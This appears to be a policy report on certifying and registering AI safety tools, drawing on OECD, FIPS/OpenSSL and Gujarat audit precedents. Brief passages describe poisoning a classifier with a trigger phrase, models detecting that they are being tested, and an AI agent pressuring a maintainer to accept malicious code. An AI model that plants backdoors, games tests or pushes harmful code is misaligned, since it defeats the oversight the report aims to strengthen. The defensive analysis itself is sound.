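The OECD reviews the catalogue twice a year and removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years. This clears out abandoned projects, but updating an entry does not require retesting the tool. Without a status history, a user who can no longer find a tool cannot tell whether its developers stopped maintaining it or someone discovered that it gave wrong answers.

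The number of tools is a poor guide to how well the catalogue covers a subject. Papademas and colleagues found many tools for transparency, fairness and robustness but far fewer for digital security. They relied on the OECD's labels, some of which came from ChatGPT, so the exact proportions may be unreliable.

### Faulty methods in published tools

The best-known evidence that bad methods get into official tools comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. The study surveyed more than 30 tools and related documents from around the world and reviewed 18 of the tools in depth, most of them from governments and international organisations.

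They counted a tool as affected if it mentioned, recommended or included any of three methods that researchers had criticised. One is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators have used since 1978 as a rough check for discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, which counts as evidence of discrimination because it is below 80%. The rule was never meant to be decisive on its own, and US guidelines allow smaller differences to count as evidence too.

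The rule can give absurd results outside hiring. Suppose a propaganda filter leaves up 99.9% of lawful English posts and 99% of lawful Arabic posts. The Arabic rate is about 99% of the English rate, so the filter passes easily. But it wrongly removes 0.1% of lawful English posts and 1% of lawful Arabic ones, so Arabic speakers lose lawful posts at ten times the rate.

The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain an AI system's decisions. LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the system's responses. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the parts of the input. Either could highlight the words that seemed to make the classifier flag a post. Kaye and Dixon cite research suggesting that both can be unsuitable for many kinds of AI system.

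Seven of the 18 tools (39%) met the study's definition. Five came from public bodies in Chile, India, Singapore (two tools) and the United States, and the other two came from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD. Kaye and Dixon treated the OECD's whole catalogue as one tool, although they found 15 affected entries in it. They also counted tools that named certain software packages containing the criticised methods.

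Some tools relied on these methods much more than others. Singapore's AI Verify software used SHAP to produce explanations, while a Chilean procurement document only mentioned that LIME could be used. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had warned in a related document that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias", but its tool was still included in the count. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* therefore makes the result sound more definite than it was.

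The 39% figure does not generalize to all AI tools. Even a random sample of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 64%, and Kaye and Dixon did not choose their tools at random. All 18 dealt with fairness and discrimination, so the study gives almost no information on how often jailbreak tests or content filters are faulty. It does show that publication by an official body does not guarantee that anyone has checked a tool's method.

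It is unclear whether the publishers have corrected the seven tools. Dixon told VentureBeat in 2023 that the OECD was willing to work with the World Privacy Forum and that she hoped for meaningful improvements within six months. The OECD's published review process still has no check for unsuitable metrics. The Forum later reported changes to Canada's process for assessing its government's algorithms, but that process was not one of the seven tools. Kaye has also studied how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore work in practice, according to Privacy on the Ground's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*.

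Kaye and Dixon recommend that every tool come with its developer's name, release date, test results, and instructions on when and when not to use it. They also want publishers to name the tool's funders and give users a way to report problems. Most of this would fit into the sample entry, but it has no field for funding and probably should.

### How a registry of AI models differs

Hadfield, who proposed the confidential register of AI models, also worked on a more detailed version of the idea, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommends that national governments require developers to register their most advanced models before deployment. Each entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power, security measures and evaluation results. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year.

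McKernon and colleagues want the registry to collect information first, without setting safety standards or requiring a licence. They argue that licensing works in industries where regulators understand the risks and how to reduce them, but that AI safety evaluations are still too immature for this. To make developers comply, governments could fine them a percentage of annual turnover and require other companies to check that a model is registered before using it.

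Some governments already had registers of AI systems in 2024. New York City listed algorithms that its agencies used in decisions affecting the public. China required the providers of certain algorithms to file basic information and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The EU's AI Act requires registration of high-risk systems, and the register serves mainly as a contact directory. McKernon and colleagues thought these efforts were too limited to give governments a good understanding of advanced models.

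Governments can use a registry of models to see which systems exist and who is responsible for them, while a registry of methods lets people check which tests they can trust. This difference affects almost every rule. Registration of models has to be compulsory because developers may want to avoid it. Developers usually want approval for their test methods, so a voluntary scheme could work for methods if it punished false claims. A method's requirements, error rate and known defects should generally be public, but much of the information about a model may be a trade secret or useful to criminals.

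The two registries also need different levels of detail. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models and keep full information only on the most capable ones. A method registry should not group versions, because a small change to a scoring script can alter every result.

A registry of models and a registry of tests would work better together. If a developer reported a model's score on a listed test, the model's entry could give the exact version of the test. If someone later found that this version rejected correct answers and made models look less capable than they were, the government could search for every model with a low score on it and ask the developers to test them again.

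### When users mistake a listing for an endorsement

Companies have a strong reason to make a listing sound like approval. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its tools and then called them "approved tools". A buyer could easily conclude that the OECD had tested the products, though the wording is understandable if an editor had accepted the submissions.

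The OECD's disclaimer doesn't solve this problem, because a buyer who reads the company's announcement may never visit the catalogue. The word "vetted" on the submission form makes the problem worse. Ofcom's disclaimer about accredited detection tools could fail in the same way once vendors advertise their accreditation.

Warnings work better when they are specific and close to the claim, as they are in some of the OECD's newer entries. The entry for an unofficial checklist based on the work of OWASP, a software security organisation, says that OWASP has not endorsed the checklist. Another entry, for software that keeps records under South Korea's AI law, says that the software does not certify compliance.

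An authority that certifies tools could go further and write the sentence that developers must use in advertisements. For the sample entry, it might be "Certified for English uploads at the default sensitivity until 31 January 2028." The advertisement would have to link to the live entry, where a buyer could see the Arabic suspension. If a developer repeatedly left out the conditions, the authority could suspend its certification. A catalogue has less power over developers, but it can at least describe its tools as "listed" and remove those whose developers claim approval.

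### Old methods and tests that developers know in advance

An approved list can also discourage people from using better methods. An assessor who uses a listed test can point to the list, while one who uses a newer test has to justify the choice. The problem is greatest where knowledge changes quickly. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after about five months, but a regulator that reviewed its list once a year might have kept the test on it for much longer.

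Developers can also train for a test once they know that a regulator will use it. Suppose that a filter catches 80% of propaganda it has never seen, and that the listed test contains 2,000 public examples. The developer trains the filter on 1,200 of them, and it learns to recognise them all. It still catches 80% of the other 800, so its score is

(1,200 + 640) / 2,000 = 92%.

The filter looks much better but is no better at catching new propaganda.

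Expiry dates help with old methods because someone has to decide whether each one is still useful. Before renewing a test, an authority should check whether its examples are still realistic, whether they have leaked into training data and whether the best tools all score about the same. A stable test could pass this review quickly. The authority also needs to start early, because if the only approved test expires before a replacement is ready, assessors will have nothing to use.

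Some faults need attention before the expiry date, so anyone should be able to report one. SLI Compliance's *ONC ACB 2026 Surveillance Plan* (2026) invites complaints, including anonymous ones, about the health record products it has certified. Anonymity would help a moderator who feared losing her job for reporting that her employer's filter didn't work. A registry of AI tools usually couldn't rely on an existing reporting system, since the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

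Open reporting could let a competitor submit false complaints, so the sample entry separates confirmed defects from unconfirmed ones. A public description of a gap in a propaganda filter could also help people get around it. The authority could tell the charity and known users about such a gap first, and publish the details after they had a reasonable time to fix it.

Private test sets are the strongest protection against training to the test. If the authority tried the filter on 500 new propaganda posts, the filter would catch about 400, or 80%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. That is too far below the public score of 92% to be chance, so the authority would know that the public score was misleading. The authority could publish a fingerprint of the private set at the start, use the set for a year and then release the posts that it can lawfully share. Outsiders could then check that nobody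 had altered the set and look for errors, while the authority moved on to a new one.

A test can also generate new data each time it is run. The OECD's catalogue includes TrustEval, an open-source toolkit that does this for AI models and uses another model to judge the answers. Developers can't prepare for the exact examples in advance, although they could still train for the type the toolkit tends to produce. Two systems would also get different questions, so a small difference in their scores might come from the questions or the judging model. A registry could reasonably approve such a toolkit for finding weaknesses before approving it for deciding which systems pass.

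## Keeping an approval valid when the software changes

An entry in a registry covers one exact release of a tool, but software needs prompt fixes to stay safe. When developers fix a certified release, users have to choose between a certified version with a known fault and a repaired but uncertified one. Regulators of cryptography have dealt with this conflict for decades.

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules certified under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. A module is the hardware or software that does the cryptography. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the certification programme, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). Independent laboratories test each module, and the programme reviews their reports and issues certificates, called validations. It has certified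 more than 5,000 modules.

One of the most widely used modules is part of OpenSSL, an open-source library that programs use to encrypt internet connections. Outside contributors help write the library, and the OpenSSL Corporation funds the upkeep of its certificates.

### Certifying only part of the code

OpenSSL's developers keep the code that needs a certificate in a separate file, the FIPS provider. The line between this code and the rest of the library is called the module boundary. According to OpenSSL's *README FIPS*, users must build the provider from certified source code but can build everything else from a newer release. In its example, a user compiles versions 3.0.0 and 3.1.0 separately and copies the older provider into the newer library. This also answers a question that a user, Tom.III, asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about whether the certified 3.0.0 provider was suitable when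 the current release was 3.0.7.

Most repairs don't change the certified code. In August 2026, OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* listed 87 security flaws found since version 3.0.0. Nine affected the FIPS provider, which is the certified code, and one possibly did. OpenSSL could fix the other 77 without affecting a certificate. One of those 77 was a 2025 flaw in the code that requests web pages, which OpenSSL (2025) described as outside the boundary of the certified code.

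Support for the certified part can also outlast public support for the release it came from. OpenSSL plans to support the certified provider from version 3.1.2 until March 2030, although it no longer maintains version 3.1 for the public.

A boundary works only if the code outside cannot undermine the code inside. NIST first certified an OpenSSL module in January 2006 but revoked the certificate that July, after questions arose about how the module interacted with outside code. It certified the module again in February 2007.

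A regulator could draw a similar boundary around the volunteers' propaganda classifier. The certified part would consist of the model's parameters, the code that prepares text for the model and the default sensitivity. The web interface and the logging code would stay outside, so the volunteers could repair those at any time. But the boundary would help the classifier less than it helps OpenSSL. An encryption function has a fixed right answer, and most of OpenSSL's flaws are in the code around it. Propagandists try to fool the model, so the most urgent fixes would usually change the certified part.

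### When the certified part has a flaw

In May 2023 OpenSSL released version 3.0.9, which fixed a low-severity flaw in the provider on some ARM processors. OpenSSL (2024) announced the following January that its certificate covered that version. For about eight months, users with those processors had to choose between the fixed version and a certified one.

OpenSSL has listed 57 flaws since it released provider 3.1.2. Six were in the provider, and one of those affected only the uncertified 3.6 version. OpenSSL suggests a workaround for each of the other five. Some are easy, such as rejecting very large keys before checking them. A harder one is to avoid making a common type of digital signature wherever an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. A company that runs its software on rented cloud servers can hardly follow that advice, because it doesn't know who is renting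 the machines next to its own.

Three of the five flaws have catalogue numbers from 2023 or 2024. NIST's certificates normally last five years and this one ends in March 2030, so NIST probably issued it in March 2025, when all three flaws were already known. The certificate accurately showed that the module had passed its tests, but a buyer could easily have taken it to mean more.

The required tests can even introduce a flaw. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an essay on a personal website, describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, that was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests that FIPS requires.

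OpenSSL's procedure would be worth copying. OpenSSL assesses whether each new flaw affects a certified module and publishes the answer, even if no fix exists yet. It can then use a special NIST route to add the repaired version to the existing certificate, while keeping earlier versions valid where possible. But the OpenSSL Corporation decides whether and when to use that route. Once public support for a release ends, the company supplies fixes for that release's module only through its support services. Users of a free, open-source module could therefore know about a flaw but have no public fix.

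### How long certification takes

A module first appears on NIST's list of modules under test at a laboratory. That list had 231 modules on 1 May 2026, according to *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a website that tracks security certificates. When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a second list. The laboratory must then pay a fee before NIST assigns the report for review as resources become available (NIST, *Modules In Process List*).

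Three open-source modules give an idea of how long this second stage takes. OpenSSL (2024) announced in January 2024 that it had submitted its 3.1 module and expected to wait months for a reviewer. OpenSSL (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had submitted version 3.5.4. CIQ (2026), a company that supports the Rocky Linux operating system, reported in February 2026 that a module based on NSS, another cryptographic library, had joined the list. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) lists the certificates for OpenSSL 3.5.4 and the NSS module.

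| Module | Submission announced | Certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 3.1.2 | January 2024 | Probably March 2025 | About 14 months |
| OpenSSL 3.5 | October 2025 | November 2026 | About 13 months |
| Rocky Linux 9 NSS | February 2026 | November 2026 | About 9 months |

CIQ had expected to wait until the second quarter of 2027, so the queue may be moving faster. Three modules are too few to establish a trend, though. The full delay is longer because developers also need time to prepare a module and have it tested. Hurst calculates that OpenSSL 3.5 took about 19 months from release to certificate.

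OpenSSL submitted version 3.5.4, but the certificate covers 3.5.9, so the developers evidently updated the module after submitting it. The certified version was soon a version behind. On 17 November 2026, the French government's cybersecurity response team, CERT-FR, warned in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026) that attackers could remotely disrupt versions earlier than 3.5.10. The warning does not specify whether the flaws are inside the module boundary.

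Customers may have to wait even longer if the manufacturer has built OpenSSL directly into its own program. Hurst points out that updating the computer's copy of OpenSSL does not update that program. The customer needs a new build from the manufacturer, which first has to test the certified module in its product.

### What happened when the old certificates expired

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that NIST retired certificates issued under FIPS 140-2, the second edition of FIPS 140, by moving them to "Historical" status on 21 September 2026. NIST had set the date years earlier, so buyers and manufacturers had plenty of warning.

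The historical modules kept working, but Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. For existing systems, NIST lets each agency weigh the risk of continuing to use a module. Allison works for CIQ, which sells certified software and has a reason to encourage upgrades, but he notes that the change did not retroactively invalidate the certificates.

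Two of OpenSSL's three certificates expired on the day of the retirement, and the new one did not arrive until November. For roughly two months, its only active certificate was for version 3.1.2, which came from a discontinued release. This fell short of OpenSSL's aim to have at least two certified modules at all times so that customers always have one to move to.

Buyers who needed the newest algorithms had even less choice. OpenSSL first included algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers in version 3.5. Hurst found that by December 2026, only 23 of 854 module records under FIPS 140-3, the current edition, covered either of two such algorithms.

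The provider from version 3.0.9 was no less secure on 22 September than it had been two days earlier. Expiry dates remove good modules along with bad ones, but they eventually force manufacturers to meet newer requirements. Barring new purchases while letting existing systems run is a sensible way to limit the disruption. This approach would suit a safety tool that has only reached its expiry date, but not one with a dangerous flaw.

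### Four rules for an urgent fix

Suppose in March 2027, a month after a regulator certifies release 2.3 of the classifier, propagandists start putting invisible characters between the letters of certain words. Readers notice nothing, but the share of propaganda the classifier catches falls from 90% to 40%. An engineer at the charity that adopted the classifier writes ten lines of code to remove the characters before the text reaches the model, and release 2.3.1 is ready that afternoon.

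| Update rule | When users get a certified fix | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | At once if the approval covers later releases, otherwise at renewal | Nobody until renewal |
| Re-approval after a significant change | At once if the change is minor, otherwise after another review | The developer, assessor or regulator |
| Changes approved in advance | After the agreed tests, perhaps in days | The regulator approves the plan and the developer applies it |
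| Continuous automated testing | After a passing result, perhaps in hours | The authority that sets the tests |

**Fixed expiry** is the simplest rule. PUBLIC's feasibility study for Ofcom mentions a proposal for accreditation to last four years, but advises checking whether that suits the pace of development and how tools can lose accuracy over time. If the approval covered only release 2.3, users would have a certified tool that missed most propaganda, while the later release that fixed the problem would be uncertified. If it covered every later release, they could have the fix immediately. But the volunteers publish monthly, so the charity could adopt 48 releases in four years without a review.

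**Re-approval after a significant change** would allow trivial repairs without a new assessment. PUBLIC suggests that Ofcom could link accreditation to a version and require a new assessment only for significantly updated ones. The old version would stay accredited until its expiry date. If Ofcom judged release 2.3.1 to be a significant update, it could still order a site to use the old version, which missed most propaganda. It could not order the site to use 2.3.1, which caught it, at least until another assessment was complete.

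PUBLIC leaves "significant" for Ofcom to define. The length of a change is a poor guide to its significance, because ten lines can affect every post the classifier reads. Arabic writers also use invisible characters legitimately, such as to control the direction of text that mixes Arabic and English, so the fix might cause new mistakes in Arabic.

For most medical devices, the manufacturer first decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must record its reasons, and the FDA can disagree later. This process is quick, but it gives the manufacturer an incentive to call a change minor. For a classifier, the regulator could set a measurable test instead. The charity would run the old and new releases on the same posts. The change would count as significant if it altered more than a stated share of decisions or raised an error rate above the certified limit.

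The comparison should always be with the certified release, because small changes add up. Suppose that the certified release wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 lawful posts, and that a release counts as minor if it wrongly flags no more than 1 in 10,000 additional posts compared with the release before it. After twelve minor releases, the false positive rate could be

(1 + 12) / 10,000 = 0.13%.

On the video site, with 10 million uploads a month, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 13,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

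**Approving changes in advance** avoids much of this argument. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, much as Tidepool could add new pumps and sensors.

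The charity's plan might cover changes to how the classifier cleans up text, and retraining on new propaganda in English and Arabic. Each release would have to catch at least 85% of 1,000 recent propaganda posts and wrongly flag none of 30,000 lawful ones in each language. Release 2.3.1 would qualify and could reach users within days. A new feature for reading text inside images would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The charity would decide whether a change fitted the plan, and the regulator could inspect its records afterwards. The charity would have to anticipate changes when writing the plan, because a plan that had not mentioned cleaning up text would not help in March.

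**Continuous automated testing** could be faster still. NIST already automatically tests the individual algorithms inside cryptographic modules by sending inputs to a program and checking its outputs. An authority could test the classifier the same way, using private test posts, and certify each release that passed.

Frequent testing gives a poor tool more chances to be lucky. If a release wrongly flags exactly 1 in 10,000 lawful posts, it still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 30,000. If the charity submits twelve such releases in a year and each faces a fresh set of posts, the chance that at least one passes is

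1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The authority would need to limit the number of attempts or use larger tests. It should also avoid reporting which posts the classifier got wrong, because a developer could gradually learn the answers.

For a tool like the classifier, the best choice is probably a plan approved in advance, with an expiry date as a backstop. If a fix falls outside the plan, the regulator could grant a provisional approval for a few weeks while an assessor examines it. In March, even a hurried check of release 2.3.1 would be better than requiring a version that missed 60% of propaganda.

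### When the AI changes and the tool does not

A tool can also become less useful even if its code stays the same. Suppose the chatbot company had the classifier certified for checking its chatbot's answers, then replaced the chatbot's model. The new model might write longer answers, use more languages or phrase propaganda more subtly than the one used in the tests. The classifier's fingerprint would still match the registry, but its test results might not apply to the new model's answers.

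Tests of AI systems become outdated in the same way, because newer models may pass them more easily or be better at detecting that they are being tested. None of the four update rules would detect this on its own if it were triggered by new releases of the tool. The conditions of approval should therefore name the AI systems or types of system that the tests covered, and a major change to one of them should prompt a new check.

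The video site has a similar problem, because propagandists change their methods. It could not detect that its classifier was getting worse by checking a random sample of uploads. If 100 of its 10 million monthly uploads are propaganda and the classifier misses 10, a moderator who checked 10,000 random unflagged uploads would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the 10.

Fresh examples from elsewhere are much more useful. Suppose the charity collects 100 new propaganda posts a month from researchers and police reports, and runs the classifier on them. At the original 90% detection rate, the classifier should catch about 90, give or take 3. If it caught only 80, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop, and the charity would have good reason to investigate.

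### How users know which version they have

A user who installs a certified tool needs to know that the copy is genuine and that it runs as the certificate requires. Installing OpenSSL's provider runs its self-tests and records a checksum that identifies the file, and OpenSSL requires users to do this on every machine. Users can also run a command that lists the provider's version separately from the library's.

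Earlier OpenSSL modules had similar safeguards. One OpenSSL security policy included a fingerprint of the official distribution file. Under an old certificate that sec-certs reproduces, any deviation from the specified verification and installation steps would make the module non-compliant.

A certified file can still be run with settings that its certificate doesn't cover. NIST's certificate for a module in the Go programming language applies only when the module is "operated in approved mode". 808bits repeats one sales engineer's claim that more than 90% of customers who buy certified security hardware turn that mode off. This is hearsay, but it is a reason to check settings as well as files. Hurst adds that one program can contain several copies of OpenSSL for different jobs, so finding a certified copy doesn't show which copy the program uses.

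A matching fingerprint proves that two files are identical. It does not prove that the file came from the source code that reviewers read. Three other kinds of evidence can help:

- A digital signature lets users confirm who released a file and that nobody has altered it since.
- A reproducible build lets independent people compile the same source code and get exactly the same file, so tampering during compilation becomes visible.
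- A provenance record is a signed account, usually from the system that built the software, of the source code, tools and steps that produced a file.

These methods work better for the classifier's code than for its model. Training the same model with the same data and settings on different chips often gives slightly different parameters. An outsider who repeated the training could compare how the two models behaved but usually could not expect identical files. The charity should therefore publish fingerprints of the training data and parameters, along with a record of how it trained the model. If the training posts are illegal to share, the assessor could check them in private.

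### When a contributor is an attacker

All of these records depend on the honesty of the people making the release. An attacker exploited this in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful code in 2021, while other accounts complained to the project's overstretched maintainer that he was too slow. Jia Tan became a maintainer too, and in February and March 2024 published two releases with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through the software that administrators use to log in remotely.

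Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March, before the releases had reached most stable versions of Linux.

Signatures would not have helped, because Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases. A script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, and the rest of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data. Comparing the release with the repository could have revealed the script, but packages of this kind often contain extra files for ordinary reasons, so a reviewer would have had to notice that this difference mattered.

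The XZ backdoor shows the risk of approving updates automatically. A malicious contributor could add training posts that teach a classifier to ignore anything containing a particular phrase. Thirty thousand ordinary test posts would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so the release would pass. An approved plan should require a second person to review changes to the training data and the build process, and to check that the release matches its public source. It could also delay routine releases by a few weeks, since slow adoption protected many Linux users from the backdoor. Urgent fixes would skip the delay but still need the second reviewer.

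AI may make it easier to pressure maintainers in this way. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Withdrawing an approval

NIST labels out-of-date certificates "historical" and those that users can no longer rely on "revoked". An agency may keep using a module with a historical certificate after considering the risk, but nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. A regulator of AI safety tools would need the same distinction, and a way to suspend certificates while it investigates.

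The charity will often be the first to know of a fault, so its certificate should require it to report serious ones promptly. But the charity may not want to lose its approval, so reports from other people would matter too. The regulator should decide whether the certificate remains valid. If there is evidence of a backdoor, the regulator should be able to suspend the certificate immediately and hear the charity's objections afterwards. If a new test suggests that detection has fallen from 90% to 83%, just below the certified minimum of 85%, the regulator has time to ask for an explanation first.

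Telling users that a tool's approval status has changed is harder for open software than for a product with a customer list, since anyone can download the classifier without giving a name. The regulator could publish each tool's status in a signed file that software can read. The video site's system could check the file every day and alert an engineer to any change. The system should not switch off the filter automatically, because a mistake in the file, or an attacker who controlled it, could disable the filter on every site at once. The charity could also warn users through its download page and mailing list.

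Some certificates depend on others. Hurst notes that manufacturers can obtain a certificate in their own name for OpenSSL's unchanged module. If NIST revoked the original certificate over a flaw in the code, it would also have to find and examine the manufacturers' certificates. A registry of AI safety tools should record such links so that a single search finds every product and certificate that relies on a withdrawn release.

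A dependent product's obligations should vary with the reason for the withdrawal. After the XZ attack, Linux distributors removed the two bad releases and went back to earlier ones. The same response would suit a backdoor in the classifier, if the charity had kept an older certified release available. If the classifier had only become less accurate, the video site could keep it running, add human checks and replace it by a fixed date. The forum might be unable to afford a replacement or the extra moderators, so before setting the date, the regulator should ask smaller users how long they need.

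## Who pays for the review and whether it stays independent

Every review, retest and investigation costs money, and whoever provides the money may be able to influence the result. Suppose a full review of the propaganda classifier costs $40,000, and the volunteers who maintain the classifier received $3,000 in donations last year. They can't pay for the review, so someone else has to.

### Five possible payers

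Applicants usually pay for the review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The volunteers could apply only if an adopter, such as the charity, paid the fee. The assessor would also have a reason to be lenient, because a disappointed applicant can hire someone else next time. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

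The three companies that use the classifier could split the cost, at about $13,300 each, and the volunteers would pay nothing. The companies want a filter that works, so the assessor would have less reason to exaggerate how well it works. But they have already installed the classifier and would like a certificate to show their customers. Each might also wait for the other two to pay, since all three would benefit from a public approval. If the video site paid alone, it could save money by leaving Arabic out of the review, even if the forum needed it.

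If the regulator pays, volunteers can apply for free and the assessor mainly has to satisfy the regulator. The cost need not be large for a government, since PUBLIC put the running cost of Ofcom's audit-only scheme at no more than £628,000 a year. But a regulator that had approved a tool might not want to pay for a test that could show the approval was a mistake, and a later government could cut the budget.

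A levy is a compulsory charge on AI developers. If developers' combined revenue were $50 billion a year, a 0.01% levy would raise $5 million, enough for 125 reviews like the classifier's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a small levy could help to expand AI auditing substantially. No developer could withhold its share to punish a strict assessor, although developers could lobby for a lower rate.

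A common fund would pool voluntary contributions from companies, charities and governments. It could start without a new law and would cost the volunteers nothing. However, contributors can leave, so if one company provided 60% of the money, the assessor might hesitate to upset that company, even if the fund's own staff chose the assessor. Donors gave Inspect Evals $50,000, so voluntary money exists, but that was one grant to a well-known project.

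Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers, which want accurate audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. This would work better for some harms than others, because an insurer may lose nothing when a news report is wrongly removed. The paper recommends no particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The best evidence comes from pollution auditing in India.

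### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in its air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator.

The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

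But plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a payment reported about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

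Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
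- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

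Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit and compares pass rates for all the pollutants in the study.

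| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passes in auditors' reports over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

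A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old system contributed to the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

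The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties help explain why those plants cut the most. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded one by less than 50%. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the others.

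Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Why the four parts needed each other

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, probably because auditors became more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time.

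Duflo and colleagues argue that no part would have worked well alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could still invent the readings and keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to do the work.

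Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the package. J-PAL, the research network to which all four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from 3ie, which helped fund the study, adds that the regulator acted on the advice to pay a predetermined fee. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and the economists warned that the effects could fade, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

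### What carries over to AI

A regulator of AI tools could copy the payment system fairly easily by collecting a levy, setting a fixed fee for each type of review and choosing the assessor itself. The volunteers would pay nothing, and neither they nor the charity nor the chatbot company could pick a lenient assessor.

Repeat checks are harder to copy because an AI investigation can cost far more than a pollution audit. A pollution audit in the new system cost about $900. Even if a repeat check cost as much as the original, checking one reading in five would add about $180 per audit. The same rule would add an average of $80,000 to a $400,000 AI investigation. Repeat checks would also need skilled people, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of the most advanced AI.

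A second AI assessment can also be hard to interpret. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. But an AI company may update its model between two tests, or serve a weaker version when its computers are busy, without telling the assessor. Two skilled teams may also find different ways to make the same model misbehave. A disagreement between two assessments would therefore be weak evidence that either assessor was dishonest.

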